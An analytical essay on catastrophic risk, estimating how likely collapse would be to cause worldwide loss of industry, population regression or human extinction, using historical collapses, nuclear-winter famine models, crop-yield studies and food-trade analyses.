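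**The Americas after 1492.** Scholars disagree by a factor of ten or more about how many people lived in the Americas before Europeans brought smallpox, measles and other diseases. Most estimates put the population loss by about 1650 above half, and many put it near 90%. Conquest, forced labour and displacement made the epidemics deadlier. Political order survived in the most populous regions because the Spanish took over from the Aztec and Inca rulers. Wismayer reports that Kemp describes the fall of the Aztecs as a handing over of empire.

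| Case | Population lost | Skills and institutions lost | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late Bronze Age, from about 1200 BC | Up to 75% in Babylonia, 40–60% in Greece, both disputed | Palace government and writing in Greece | Smaller states in much of the region; writing returned to Greece after about 400 years |
| Western Roman Empire, fifth century | 90–97% in the city of Rome; uncertain elsewhere | Large towns, imperial administration, and coinage in Britain | Weaker kingdoms on the continent within decades; small kingdoms in Britain by about 600 |
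| Classic Maya, 750–1050 | Perhaps 60–75% if higher mortality lasted throughout | Many cities and their dynasties | Cities and writing continued elsewhere |
| Black Death in Europe, mid-fourteenth century | Up to 50% | Little | States survived, but population took generations to recover |
| The Americas after 1492 | Above 50% by about 1650, perhaps 90% | Indigenous empires and much local knowledge | Colonial rule |

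Of the five cases, only the Americas may have lost as large a share of their people as regression would require, and the loss took more than a century. The cases also suggest that mortality and political collapse are only loosely connected. Europe's governments survived the loss of up to half its people. Roman Britain lost its government and towns, though there is no sign that a single disaster killed half the population.

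### Whether ordinary people were better off

Kemp argues that many people gained from collapse. Much of the evidence for chaos comes from those who lost most, so a regressed world might be less disordered than that evidence suggests. An inscription in the tomb of Ankhtifi, a governor in southern Egypt after the Old Kingdom fell around 2181 BC, describes people so hungry that they ate their children. Ankhtifi had a motive to exaggerate, since the inscription credits him with saving the region. Archaeologists have found signs of drought and conflict from that time but little evidence of mass starvation, and the graves of commoners became richer. Poems lamenting the same period complain at length that the poor have become rich.

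For Rome, Kemp relies mainly on skeletons. Taller people with fewer cavities and bone lesions have usually eaten better and been ill less often. People in Italy were growing taller before the rise of Rome. The increase slowed so much under the empire that they ended up 8 cm shorter than if the earlier trend had continued. After the fall, heights increased across continental Europe. Kemp suggests this was because people no longer had to grow grain for the tax collector, ate more meat and caught fewer diseases in cities.

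A larger study, *Health and Wealth in the Roman Empire* (Jongman, Jacobs and Klein Goldewijk, 2019), complicates this story. It used skeletal data from some 10,000 individuals and found that health declined until the first century AD, then began to improve more than three centuries before the western empire fell. Health was worse when the population was larger, but also when wages and diets were better, which points to crowding and disease as the main problem, more than hunger caused by taxes. If so, fewer people would mean better health whether or not the state survived. Quade and Gowland add in *Modelling Health during Societal Collapse* that earlier researchers studying bones sometimes struggled to find any link between health and political change.

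The Black Death is a useful comparison because living standards rose after it without a collapse. Labour became scarce, so workers could bargain for higher wages. Men grew taller. Women appear to have become shorter, which Kemp attributes to better nutrition, since girls who eat well reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. He may be right, but height is a weak test of living standards if both an increase and a decrease can count as evidence of improvement.

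All of these comparisons also leave out the dead. A peasant whose wages doubled in 1360 was better off than his father, but plague had killed perhaps half of the people who might have shared in the gain. It is reasonable to conclude from several cases that survivors later lived better, but the bones alone cannot show that collapse was good for ordinary people.

### Panic, cooperation and armed groups

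Kemp argues that disasters usually lead to cooperation rather than mass disorder. In fires, floods and hurricanes, most people help one another, and those with many social ties are likelier to survive than armed loners. Sociologists who study disasters have reported much the same since the 1950s. The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes argued that life without a ruler would be a war of all against all, and many people still expect something similar after a disaster. Kemp cites a survey of 448 British citizens and emergency professionals in which the belief that disasters lead to mass disorder was common.

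The blackout in New York in July 1977 was an exception. Arson and looting spread, 550 police officers were injured and police arrested 4,500 looters. Kemp blames the city's economic troubles as well as the loss of power. A much larger blackout in August 2003 led to very little looting in New York, so losing power was evidently not enough on its own to cause widespread looting.

Most of this research covers days or weeks, when people can reasonably expect outside help, so we can learn much less from it about the third year without a harvest. Failed states are a better guide to that, and their record is much worse. In his *Aeon* essay, Kemp puts deaths in Iraq at 100,000 in the first year and a half after the 2003 invasion, and notes that the slave trade re-emerged in Libya after its government fell in 2011. Syria's civil war has killed about 656,500 people, roughly 3% of the pre-war population,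 and displaced about 14 million.

In Syria, twenty-one people left their homes for each one who died, and Kemp uses these figures to argue that most people flee from violence and survive. He also argues that a small part of society does the killing, mostly young men with military experience who hope to take power. Among 3,539 skeletons from the ancient Near East, injuries were most common when the first states formed and again when new states replaced the Bronze Age empires. This is evidence against Hobbes's picture of neighbours turning on one another, but a small part of society can still kill many people. Kemp told The Great Simplification that about 3% of Rwandans took part in the violence of the 1994 genocide. They killed at least half a million people in about a hundred days.

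Somalia is the most disputed case. Mohamed Siad Barre's government fell in 1991 after years of civil war and repression. Kemp reports that a decade later the share of mothers dying in childbirth had fallen by 30%, infant mortality by 24% and extreme poverty by almost 20%. Somalia had improved on most measures even relative to Kenya, Ethiopia and Djibouti, though school enrolment and adult literacy had fallen. He concludes that the country was better off without a state.

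The comparison starts with Somalia under one of Africa's more brutal governments and then skips the next ten years. In that gap, rival militias destroyed much of the capital, and a famine in 1991–92 killed some 200,000 people or more. Foreign food aid and tens of thousands of foreign troops eventually helped contain the famine. Somalis abroad also sent money home, which they could not have done if the countries they had moved to had collapsed too. Somalia shows that people can rebuild a tolerable life without a central government, given time and outside help, but that a great many can die before they do.

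A world without states might settle at almost any level of violence. Among 15 modern hunter-gatherer groups that Kemp discusses, killings ranged from 1 to 1,018 per 100,000 people a year. He points out that ranchers and other intruders committed many of the killings in the most violent groups, and that archaeologists have found few signs of war before farming. But survivors of an industrial collapse would mostly be farmers with stored food and modern weapons, and by Kemp's own account of history, organised violence starts under those conditions.

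### Whether states re-form

Brief anarchy would not amount to regression, and neither would division into smaller kingdoms, because people would still live under governments in those kingdoms. Egypt's central government disappeared for about 126 years after the Old Kingdom, but provincial governors went on ruling. China was divided for some 550 years before the Qin unified it in 221 BC. Its states were often at war but well organised.

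Kemp's book contains at least one exception to Wismayer's claim that large hierarchical states "invariably" re-emerged after collapses, stronger than before. Cahokia, a city of 10,000 to 15,000 people near the Mississippi, lost half its population within fifty years of its first troubles. Just over a century later, people had left the site and the land for hundreds of kilometres around it. No city replaced it before Europeans came. In Greece, sizeable states did return, but only after several centuries.

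Kemp's theory of how the first states arose may explain what separates the two outcomes. The first of his three conditions is food that officials can see, seize and store, which in practice means grain. Wheat keeps for decades, whereas most root crops last about six months and can stay hidden in the ground. People in New Guinea began farming about as early as Egyptians did, but they grew bananas, yams and taro and never formed a state of their own. The second condition is a weapon that a small group can monopolise, such as the bronze sword. The third is land that people can't easily leave, such as the Nile valley, which has desert on both sides. Cahokia's farmers grew maize, but they could move elsewhere.

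If this is right, some conditions after a global catastrophe would favour new states. Survivors would probably grow grain wherever they could, and whoever held the remaining ammunition would have an advantage over everyone else. With fewer than a billion people, though, much of the world's farmland would be empty, so people could escape a bad ruler as easily as the Cahokians did. Escape would be harder if the catastrophe left only a few regions fit for farming. Refugees would crowd into those regions, which would be as hard to leave as the Nile valley.

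The first states typically appeared about 3,000 years after intensive farming began. We shouldn't expect a similar delay after a modern collapse. Kemp thinks early rulers failed partly because their subjects weren't used to being ruled and partly because the rulers often had no writing. Survivors today would know what a state is, and many would have served in an army or worked in an office.

History therefore gives no good reason to put the chance of lasting disorder, *D* in the chain, near either zero or one. Densely populated grain-growing regions have usually regained some kind of government within a century or two, and often much sooner. But Britain, Greece and the area around Cahokia show that one region can go a century without lasting states. The collapses considered here are well-known cases picked out by historians, so the share that recovered is not a probability of recovery. For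 most of the world to go without states at the same time would take a much more widespread collapse than any of them.

### How well the comparison carries over to today

Past societies often recovered with help from outsiders. The Greeks learned to write again by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose cities had survived the end of the Bronze Age. Missionaries from Rome brought Latin writing back to the English kingdoms after 597. After a global collapse there would be no surviving society to learn from, so recovery may take longer than the times in the table. Migration would also help less than it did for the millions of Syrians who survived by crossing a border into a country with food and a working government.

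People in the past could also fall back on farming, because most of them already farmed. More than half the world's population now lives in cities, and the United Nations expects about two-thirds to do so by 2050. Kemp estimates that the average European uses about 230,000 calories of energy a day in all forms, compared with 4,000 for an ice-age hunter-gatherer. His "Somalia–Denmark rule" says that the more a state does for its citizens, and the more they rely on it, the worse its collapse will be for them. He adds that modern weapons could make the violence far worse, and that failures spread more easily through closely connected systems. For these reasons he thinks a modern collapse would be much more severe than those of the past, and he expects our own society to bring one about.

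There is also a reasonable case that modern societies are more resilient than past ones. Linear B vanished because only a few palace clerks could read it, and the palaces that employed them were gone. More than 80% of people can now read, and libraries on every inhabited continent hold copies of the same textbooks. On the podcast, Kemp described research on natural disasters which found that states with more administrative capacity were more resilient, especially if they were also democratic. Rich countries can also lose a large part of their income before anyone goes hungry, which premodern peasants could not. Roman doubts that most natural catastrophes reach far enough to cause widespread collapse, though he regards the complexity of modern society as a reason for concern.

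Kemp's argument is mostly about how bad a collapse would be where it happened, while the reply is mostly about how likely collapse is to happen everywhere, so both could be right. Denmark might suffer more from losing its government than Somalia did, while other countries kept theirs. If 95% of the world's states failed, about ten would remain, and they could help their neighbours recover, as the Phoenicians helped the Greeks. Whether any would remain depends on how much each state relies on the others for fuel, fertiliser and machinery, and past collapses offer no real precedent for that dependence.

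## Judging whether industry would fail worldwide, and how many people would remain

The second factor in the chain is the chance that a catastrophe leads to a worldwide loss of industry. Researchers have modelled in some detail how such a loss would affect harvests, but they have done much less to estimate how likely it is. Most of the evidence therefore comes from considering how the damage would spread and where it would stop.

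### How one failure leads to another

Suppose the power goes off across a continent and stays off. Refineries stop, and so do the pumps at filling stations. Waterworks and telephone exchanges switch to generators and batteries, which last for hours or days unless more diesel arrives. Over the following weeks, the plants that turn natural gas into nitrogen fertiliser shut down, along with the factories that make pesticides and tractor parts. Lorries and ships run short of fuel, which cuts off supplies to places that still have power.

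Each failure also makes the others harder to repair. In *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture*, Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues (2023) point to the large transformers in electricity grids, which manufacturers often build to order over 12 to 24 months. A grid operator that loses one can order a replacement from abroad, but if hundreds burn out at once in many countries, the factories that make them may have no power or steel, and their workers may be looking for food.

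Kemp argues in his Aeon essay that groups and institutions, rather than individuals, now hold much of our practical knowledge. If so, a skill could disappear when a company breaks up, even if most of its staff survive.

Existing stocks would delay shortages for a while. Farming uses oil products equivalent to about 111 million tonnes of oil a year, and Moersdorf and colleagues cite an estimate of 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage. That would last about 16 months if farmers got all of it. Fertiliser is scarcer, since the yearly surplus is only about 12% of what farmers use. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months.

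### Shocks to equipment, workers and sunlight

Some shocks mainly destroy equipment. A nuclear weapon that explodes high in the atmosphere causes no immediate harm to people, but its electromagnetic pulse could damage electronics across the contiguous United States. A severe solar storm can ruin transformers, and coordinated cyberattacks might disable many grids. Fields and farmers would be unharmed at first, and most deaths would come later, from hunger and disease. In these cases the loss of industry would cause the catastrophe instead of following it. The chain of probabilities still applies, because P(*C*) × P(*L* | *C*) is the chance that both happen, in either order.

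A pandemic leaves equipment intact but kills the people who run it, or frightens them into staying home. Luisa Rodriguez, studying whether the collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction, considers a disease that kills half of humanity and damages nothing else. One expert told her that some specialists expect the economy to collapse once 40% of people have died or stopped working, though she found no written source for this. A few of the people she cites think civilisation would probably collapse if 50% of the population died, or even fewer. Most of the experts she spoke to thought power, water and food systems might fail for a time in some regions, but were exceedingly unlikely to fail everywhere.

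Rodriguez agrees with the majority because four billion people would still be alive and the disease would hit some regions less hard than others. She counts any failure of more than six months as a collapse, so a failure that lasted for years, as the loss of industry does here, should be even less likely.

Soot from burning cities, or dust and sulphur from an asteroid impact or eruption, would block sunlight. Factories far from the disaster would be undamaged, but harvests would fail and factory workers would go hungry. Some countries might still have electricity for months while running out of food. A full-scale nuclear war could combine these kinds of damage, since the bombs would destroy equipment and kill workers, and the fires might then darken the sky.

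### Crop yields without industry

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated how much food farmers could grow after a worldwide loss of electricity. They divided the world's cropland into squares up to about nine kilometres across and fitted a statistical model relating today's yields of four crops to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then changed these inputs to match a world without power.

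In the first year, farmers still have fuel for their tractors and about a tenth of the usual fertiliser and pesticides, but they cannot irrigate with powered pumps. From the second year they have no machinery, artificial fertiliser or pesticides, and their only nitrogen comes from the manure of the cattle that pull the ploughs.

| Crop | Fall in yield, first year | Fall in yield, later years |
|---|---|---|
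| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Maize | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |

The losses would be largest where farming is most industrial. Parts of central Europe could lose up to 75% of their yields, while the average loss across Africa would be about 26%. African farmers would lose less because they now use less fertiliser and machinery, which also means their yields are already lower.

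The true losses would probably be larger than those in the table. The researchers had no worldwide data on crop varieties, so their estimates still include the benefit of modern seed. Most maize farmers plant hybrids bred to yield well for a single year, and seed saved from those plants may do badly. The model also overestimates yields in the poorest fields, which are the best guide to farming without industry. It predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a result the researchers find surprising and attribute partly to mismatched data. An earlier estimate assumed that yields would return to pre-industrial levels, a fall of about 60%. That seems a reasonable pessimistic figure, and it would still leave two-fifths of today's harvest.

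### Famine after a nuclear war

A 2022 study of famine after nuclear war linked models of the climate, crops and fisheries. The researchers simulated the weather for 15 years after a given mass of soot entered the upper atmosphere. They used the results to estimate harvests of maize, rice, soybeans and spring wheat, and the marine fish catch. Then they calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, assuming that people had eaten all stored food in the first year and that international food trade had stopped.

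The table shows results for a version in which people eat half of the grain now fed to animals. The last column is the model's 2010 population of 6.7 billion minus the number of people without food.

| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons used | Killed by the explosions | Without food by the end of year two | Still with food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 6.4 billion |
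| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 5.8 billion |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion | 5.3 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion | 4.6 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 4.2 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 1.4 billion |

The first five rows describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, in which weapons also hit China. In that war, the average temperature over cropland falls by almost 15°C at its lowest. By comparison, the whole planet was only about 5°C cooler than now in the last ice age. Crop calories fall by around 90% in the third and fourth years.

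Even the largest war leaves about 1.4 billion people with food, more than the one-billion limit for regression. Subtracting the 360 million people killed by the explosions would mostly count the same deaths twice, because people in the United States, Russia and China already have almost no food in the model.

The real number of survivors could be much lower or much higher than 1.4 billion. The calculation assumes that each country distributes its food to keep as many people alive as possible, giving some people just enough and everyone else nothing, which no government is likely to manage. It also stops at the second year, before the worst harvests, and leaves out shortages of fuel and fertiliser. On the other hand, it assumes that farmers don't switch to hardier crops or plant in warmer places, and that nobody grows seaweed or builds greenhouses.

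The same soot would damage the ozone layer. *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026) used existing simulations of wars producing 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot to estimate extra deaths from skin cancer in the United States, China and Russia. It found that even the smaller war would cause thousands of these deaths, with effects lasting a century. Those deaths would make almost no difference to the world's population. Ultraviolet damage to crops might matter more, but the famine model leaves it out.

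### The dispute over soot

All these famine estimates depend on how much soot reaches the stratosphere, and scientists disagree about that. A modeller has to estimate how many weapons explode and where, how much of each city can burn, how far the fires spread, how much soot they make and how high it rises. The height matters because rain removes smoke from the lower atmosphere fairly quickly, while smoke in the stratosphere, above the weather, can stay for years.

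The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviews the evidence at the request of the US Congress. The committee did no modelling of its own and did not say which kind of war would lead to which outcome. It found especially large uncertainties in the fires and their emissions, and in how people would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide because building materials and safety standards have changed. Separate fires can merge into a firestorm with a strong column of rising air if there is plenty to burn, but with less fuel the wind may drive a line of flames along the ground. A blast can put out fires, but it can also leave smouldering rubble that starts new ones.

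The committee also thought that many earlier studies assumed wars that were too large. Some had both sides use their whole arsenals, while the committee thought they would more likely use about half. Its largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, compared with 4,400 in the famine study. If soot rose in proportion to the number of warheads, 2,000 would produce about 68 million tonnes, or less if many of the targets were missile silos or bases far from cities.

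In *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, Ross (2025) reports that scientists at universities and civilian agencies mostly expect nuclear war to cause severe cooling, while those at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons mostly do not. Both sides largely agree that a great deal of soot in the upper atmosphere would cool the planet, but they disagree about whether that much soot would get there.

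Ross suspects that institutional interests affect the laboratories' judgement, because the case for being able to strike first would be weaker if the war would starve the attacker too. He doesn't think the university scientists are politically neutral either, and he accepts that many of the uncertainties are real. Motives on both sides are a reason to read the work carefully, but they aren't evidence of how high smoke would rise over a burning city.

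Smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019–20 absorbed sunlight, warmed up and rose high into the stratosphere, where it remained for months. This is some direct evidence for the mechanism in the climate models. But those fires put at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot into the stratosphere, and the smallest war in the table would put in 250 times as much. Forest fires also provide little evidence about how much soot a burning city would produce.

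Brian Toon, who worked on the 2022 famine study, lectured on nuclear winter at Stanford University in October 2026. CISAC's announcement of the lecture, *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), lists the same steps from targets to harvests as unresolved. It also states that environmental change and social breakdown could kill ten times as many people as the explosions. A United Nations panel expects to publish its own assessment in 2027.

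The dispute affects the risk of regression most for the largest wars. Even in the university scientists' model, more than four billion people would still have food after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. If the weapons laboratories are right, a nuclear war could still push the population below a billion, but mainly by destroying infrastructure and the trade that depends on it.

### How the damage would spread through trade

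A country that escapes the bombs and the cold can still lose the imported grain it depends on. In *Food trade disruption after global catastrophes*, Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) used 2022 data to map the trade in wheat, maize, rice and soybeans. They reduced each country's exports by the same percentage as its yields fell, and assumed that countries would not find new suppliers.

After a war that produces 37 million tonnes of soot, most countries lose 50–100% of their food imports. After a worldwide loss of infrastructure, most lose 25–50%. If both happen together, many lose 70–100%. The war harms trade more because the cold caused by the soot hits big northern exporters such as the United States, Canada and Russia, while losing infrastructure reduces yields more evenly across countries. After such a war, Australia is the only major wheat exporter left, so an Australian export ban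 would effectively end the world's wheat trade.

The researchers describe their results as the least disruption to expect, partly because their model reduces a country's exports only in proportion to its harvest. If a country that exports half its wheat lost half its harvest, the remainder would be just enough for its own people, and its government would probably stop exports. In the model, it still exports half as much as before. The model also assumes that ships keep sailing. Jehn and colleagues accept that a loss of infrastructure could be worse than the cold once fuel and transport are taken into account.

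### Whether an industrial region would survive

Even a very destructive shock might not reach every industrial country. An electromagnetic pulse would mainly affect the countries at war and their neighbours, and most solar storms affect particular regions. Moersdorf and colleagues chose a worldwide failure as a worst case and did not argue that it was likely. A war in the Northern Hemisphere would also put somewhat less soot over the Southern Hemisphere, where the oceans moderate the cold.

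The best-known candidates for survival are islands. Boyd and Wilson, two researchers in New Zealand, looked for places that could survive a sudden loss of sunlight. According to the University of Otago, where Nick Wilson is a professor, they applied nuclear-winter crop models to 38 island nations and compared factors that might make each society more resilient. Australia and New Zealand did best. In The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023), Wilson says New Zealand exports enough food to feed its own people several times over, and that they would still have enough to eat after losing 61% of their crops.

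The 2022 famine study also found that Australia would do much better than most countries. Wheat would provide almost half of its calories once trade stopped, and under most of the war scenarios the modelled wheat either grows better in the cooler weather or loses little. The result depends heavily on wheat, all of which the study models as spring wheat. The researchers also expect refugees to arrive from Asia and elsewhere, which would leave less food per person.

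But food alone would not keep Australia and New Zealand industrial, as Boyd and Wilson acknowledge. New Zealand no longer has an oil refinery, and its farms depend on imported diesel, pesticides and machinery. They warn that a collapse in trade could deindustrialise both countries, and against assuming that institutions and technology there would survive intact. They advise both countries to focus more on preparing to maintain transport, energy and manufacturing without imports than on developing emergency foods.

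A collapse of this kind might take years. Even if New Zealand rationed its diesel and kept its power stations running, its bearings and circuit boards would wear out and its medicines would run out. The country would have to learn to make substitutes, or find a trading partner, before too many of its machines stopped. Australia would be an obvious partner because it has coal, iron ore and far more people, but it buys many of its machines and electronics from the same northern countries.

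The definition of lost industry includes the words "nearly all of the world" to allow for remnants, such as a town with its own dam. A region that could make its own generators, engines and fertiliser would be more than a remnant. If Australia managed this while every other country lost its industry, billions of people might die and most states might disappear. This would be the worst collapse in history but not a worldwide regression, because Australian engineers and machines could start to restore industry elsewhere well within a century.

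The chance that no such region survives depends on how strongly their failures are correlated. Suppose, for illustration, that Australia, New Zealand, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa each had an 80% chance of losing their industry after a large war. If those chances were independent, the chance of all five losing it would be 0.8⁵, or 33%. If all five depended on the same missing imports, it could be as high as 80%. The second case may be closer to the truth. In *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American security organisation, argues that even a "limited" nuclear exchange could lead to soaring food prices, economic shocks and failures of water and power far from any explosion.

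Given these arguments, a worldwide loss of industry is unlikely after a disaster that only just meets the 10% threshold, because billions of people would remain and many countries could probably maintain their power stations and factories. Such a loss is a serious possibility after a full-scale nuclear war with widespread electromagnetic pulses. Rodriguez's experts disagreed about the cases in between, such as a pandemic that kills half of humanity.

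### How many people the land could feed

The chain of probabilities assumes that a world without industry could not feed more than a billion people for long. One way to check this is to estimate its carrying capacity, the number of people its farming could support. Soot would mostly clear within about ten years, so carrying capacity over a century depends mainly on the yields of farming without industry in normal sunlight.

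The calculation multiplies today's population of about 8 billion by the fraction that remains after each change. The yield losses are published figures. They are the smallest and largest falls that Moersdorf and colleagues found for any crop, followed by the older estimate of 60%. The assumptions about cropland and distribution are round numbers chosen to show their effect.

| Step, with assumptions from favourable to harsh | Favourable | Middle | Harsh |
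|---|---|---|---|
| Today's population | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion | 8.0 billion |
| Yields fall by 35%, 48% or 60% | 5.2 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| People eat half, half or none of the crops now fed to animals | 6.4 | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| Household waste is 10%, 20% or 40% of food | 7.3 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| Farmers work all, three-quarters or half of today's cropland | 7.3 | 3.9 | 1.2 |
| All, three-quarters or half of the food reaches people who need it | 7.3 | 2.9 | 0.6 |

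The figure for diet comes from the 2022 famine study. In its smallest war scenario, giving people half of the livestock feed raised available calories by about 24%. Households now waste about 20% of their food. They might waste less if hungry, but more food could spoil without refrigerators and dry warehouses.

Yield losses alone do not bring the total below one billion. That would take a fall of 87.5%, and even the worst-hit regions in the model lose about 75%. If half the cropland is also lost, and then half the remaining food is lost to poor distribution, the total is 0.8 billion with yields down by 60% and 1.04 billion with yields down by 48%. Adding animal feed to the food supply raises the 60% case to 0.99 billion. The average person has about 2,855 calories of food available a day, or roughly 2,280 after waste. If people could survive on the 1,911 that the famine study treats as a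 minimum, every total in the table would rise by about a fifth.

How much land farmers could work would depend on animals and tools as well as people. Moersdorf and colleagues assume that one draft animal can work five hectares. The world has roughly 1.5 billion hectares of cropland, so farmers would need about 300 million animals to work it all, a fifth of the cattle alive in 2014. But modern cattle are bred for meat and milk, few are trained to pull a plough, and hungry people might eat them first. There would also be far too few ploughs and harnesses.

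Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues (2016) are more hopeful. In *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled*, they conclude that methods which need no industry could feed everyone several times over. Pre-industrial yields were not always far below modern ones. They note that Japan's rice yield in 1870 was only about 40% below the world average in 2000. But they consider what is technically possible and leave economics and politics for later work. That amounts to assuming that people would solve the problems in the last two rows of the table, which determine whether the total falls below one billion.

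The middle case, 2.9 billion, is about three times the world's population in 1800. No pre-industrial society has supported that many people, but farmers now have more cleared land and better crop varieties than they did in 1800. The chain must therefore include another factor, the chance that, given a worldwide loss of industry, the population falls below one billion and stays there for a century.

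That factor also depends on disorder. Armed groups that steal seed, kill oxen or block roads reduce the land farmers can work and the food that reaches the hungry. A world that kept its governments might feed two or three billion people without industry, which would make it too populous and too orderly to fit the definition of regression. If governments collapsed, the resulting disorder could also disrupt the food supply enough to leave only a small population, and the world would then fit the definition in both respects.

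### Why the population could fall further at first

Carrying capacity is the number of people the land could support once farmers had suitable seed, working animals and the skills to use them. They would have few of these in the first years. Food reserves would run out in months, while an ox takes several years to raise and train. People might eat the grain needed for planting. Many would live in cities far from any farm with food to spare, and hunger would make them more vulnerable to disease.

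In a nuclear winter, the gap would be even wider. The land might be able to feed billions of people again once the sky cleared, but the population would have to grow back from the low point that starvation had left.

Rodriguez roughly estimates how low that point could be, even without any change in the climate. In her case of a pandemic that kills half of humanity, she also considers what would happen if power, water and industrial farming did fail everywhere. She expects several billion people to live at first on food left in shops and warehouses, and several tens of millions to survive indefinitely after a period of hoarding and violence.

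Moersdorf and colleagues' yields would feed about four billion people in the same world. The estimates differ mostly because theirs describes what fields could produce, while hers depends on how many people would be able to farm them. She starts with the one to two billion people who are subsistence farmers now, allows for half of them dying, and assumes that at least a tenth of the survivors would still have the land, tools and knowledge to feed themselves. That gives 50 to 100 million people. She treats this as a minimum, so it is weak evidence that the population would fall that far.

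After a low point of this kind, the population could stay below a billion for a century even if the land could feed many more. The US Census Bureau's estimates imply that the world's population grew by 0.3% to 0.5% a year in the eighteenth century. At 0.5%, a population of 600 million would take about a hundred years to reach a billion. Survivors with plenty of empty farmland might have larger families. If the population grew by 1% a year, it would have to fall below about 370 million to stay under a billion for a century.

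## Judging whether collapse would end in extinction

If industry failed worldwide, tens or hundreds of millions of people might still be alive several years later. Humanity would die out only if something then killed them all or left them in groups too small and scattered to last. The chance of avoiding both is *S*, the survival factor in the chain of probabilities.

One of the fullest attempts to estimate this risk is Rodriguez (2020), *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction*. She asks whether a collapse would kill everyone "fairly directly", meaning within about a generation. She does not consider how likely the catastrophes are, whether a second one might strike the survivors, or whether centuries of stagnation might end in extinction. She calls the work a first step. She says she spent five to ten hours on food and water and an hour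 or two each on fighting and natural disasters, using popular books and interviews as well as academic papers.

### Three catastrophes

| Killed at first | Left alive | Other damage | Example | How many she expects to last | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None to infrastructure or climate | Pandemic | Several tens of millions, if civilisation collapsed | Below 0.01% |
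| 90% | 800 million | Major damage to infrastructure, severe cooling | Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Hundreds of thousands to hundreds of millions | 1–10% |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive damage to infrastructure, temporary cooling | War with nuclear and biological weapons | Tens of thousands | 10–30% |

Rodriguez states her conclusions in phrases such as "very unlikely" and gives a probability range for each. The last column lists those ranges as Grilo (2022) quotes them in *Probability of extinction for various types of catastrophes*. Rodriguez calls extinction after a 99.99% loss "fairly likely" in one sentence, but a reader pointed out that she calls it "fairly unlikely" in the rest of her post.

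She thinks that even with infrastructure and climate intact, extinction becomes more likely than not somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors, a loss of 99.999% to 99.9999% of humanity.

Her figure for the pandemic includes her view that industry would probably keep running somewhere. The chain requires the chance of extinction given a worldwide loss of industry, which must be higher, but she gives no separate number for that. Her nuclear war scenario is closer to the one in the chain. One reader thought even 1% was too high for that scenario, because 800 million is about the world's population in 1750 and yields of some major crops have increased by more than 600% since then. Much of that increase depends on fertiliser and machinery, which survivors would lack.

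### What survivors would eat and drink

Rodriguez borrows the idea of a "grace period" from Lewis Dartnell's book *The Knowledge*. For a time after the catastrophe, people could live on what was left in shops, warehouses and grain stores while they learned to produce food. How long this lasts depends mostly on how many people share the supplies.

Water would run short first. People buy about a million bottles of water a minute, and Rodriguez assumes that thirty days' worth, roughly 43 billion bottles, is in storage. At one bottle a day, four billion people would finish them in eleven days. Some water mains run on gravity and would keep flowing without power, but most people would soon depend on rivers, lakes and wells and have to purify the water.

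Rodriguez estimates that food would last a population in the billions for several months to a year. One reader calculated that strictly rationed stocks would last about seven months from the end of the year, but only half as long from just before the northern harvest. Rodriguez later gave a much shorter figure, a week or two for grain, in an interview, *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021). The usual estimate of world reserves, four to seven months, fits her earlier figure better.

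Supplies would last longer with fewer survivors. They might last a few hundred million people up to a decade. For 800,000 people, the scarcest supplies would in theory last at least fifty years, even though she assumes that the catastrophe destroys 55% of supplies. But most food would spoil long before anyone could eat it, so she expects the supplies to last several years or decades.

People would then have to feed themselves, and past expeditions suggest this could be hard without local knowledge. More than a hundred men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic, where Inuit hunters had lived for thousands of years. Burke and Wills's party starved in the Australian desert, partly because they didn't know how local people prepared nardoo, a plant that slowly depletes the body of vitamin B1 unless it is processed correctly.

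Rodriguez replies that survivors would have books that the explorers lacked. She looked in a popular survival handbook for the information that would have saved these expeditions and found nearly all of it. Survivors would also have knives, matches, tarpaulins and plastic bottles. She guesses that 5% to 25% of people with no experience of farming or hunting could meet their needs while they learned. Her argument against extinction doesn't depend on these novices, because the world already has so many subsistence farmers.

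A nuclear winter would be much harder to survive. In the models she cites, temperatures fall by 10–30°C in the Northern Hemisphere but by 5–10°C in the Southern, where she expects some farming to remain possible in Australia, New Zealand and perhaps South America and central Africa. Elsewhere, people would have to fish or grow food in unfamiliar ways for up to ten years. A reader noted that crops able to survive a cold tropical climate mostly grow far from the tropics, so someone would have to bring the seed there. Starving people might also hunt edible animals to extinction, leaving survivors with less to live on than early hunter-gatherers had.

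These difficulties could kill hundreds of millions of people. They would cause extinction only if no group could survive them, not even coastal communities that already live by fishing. Several experts told Rodriguez that they did not expect humanity to fall below the number needed for recovery even after an extreme loss of sunlight.

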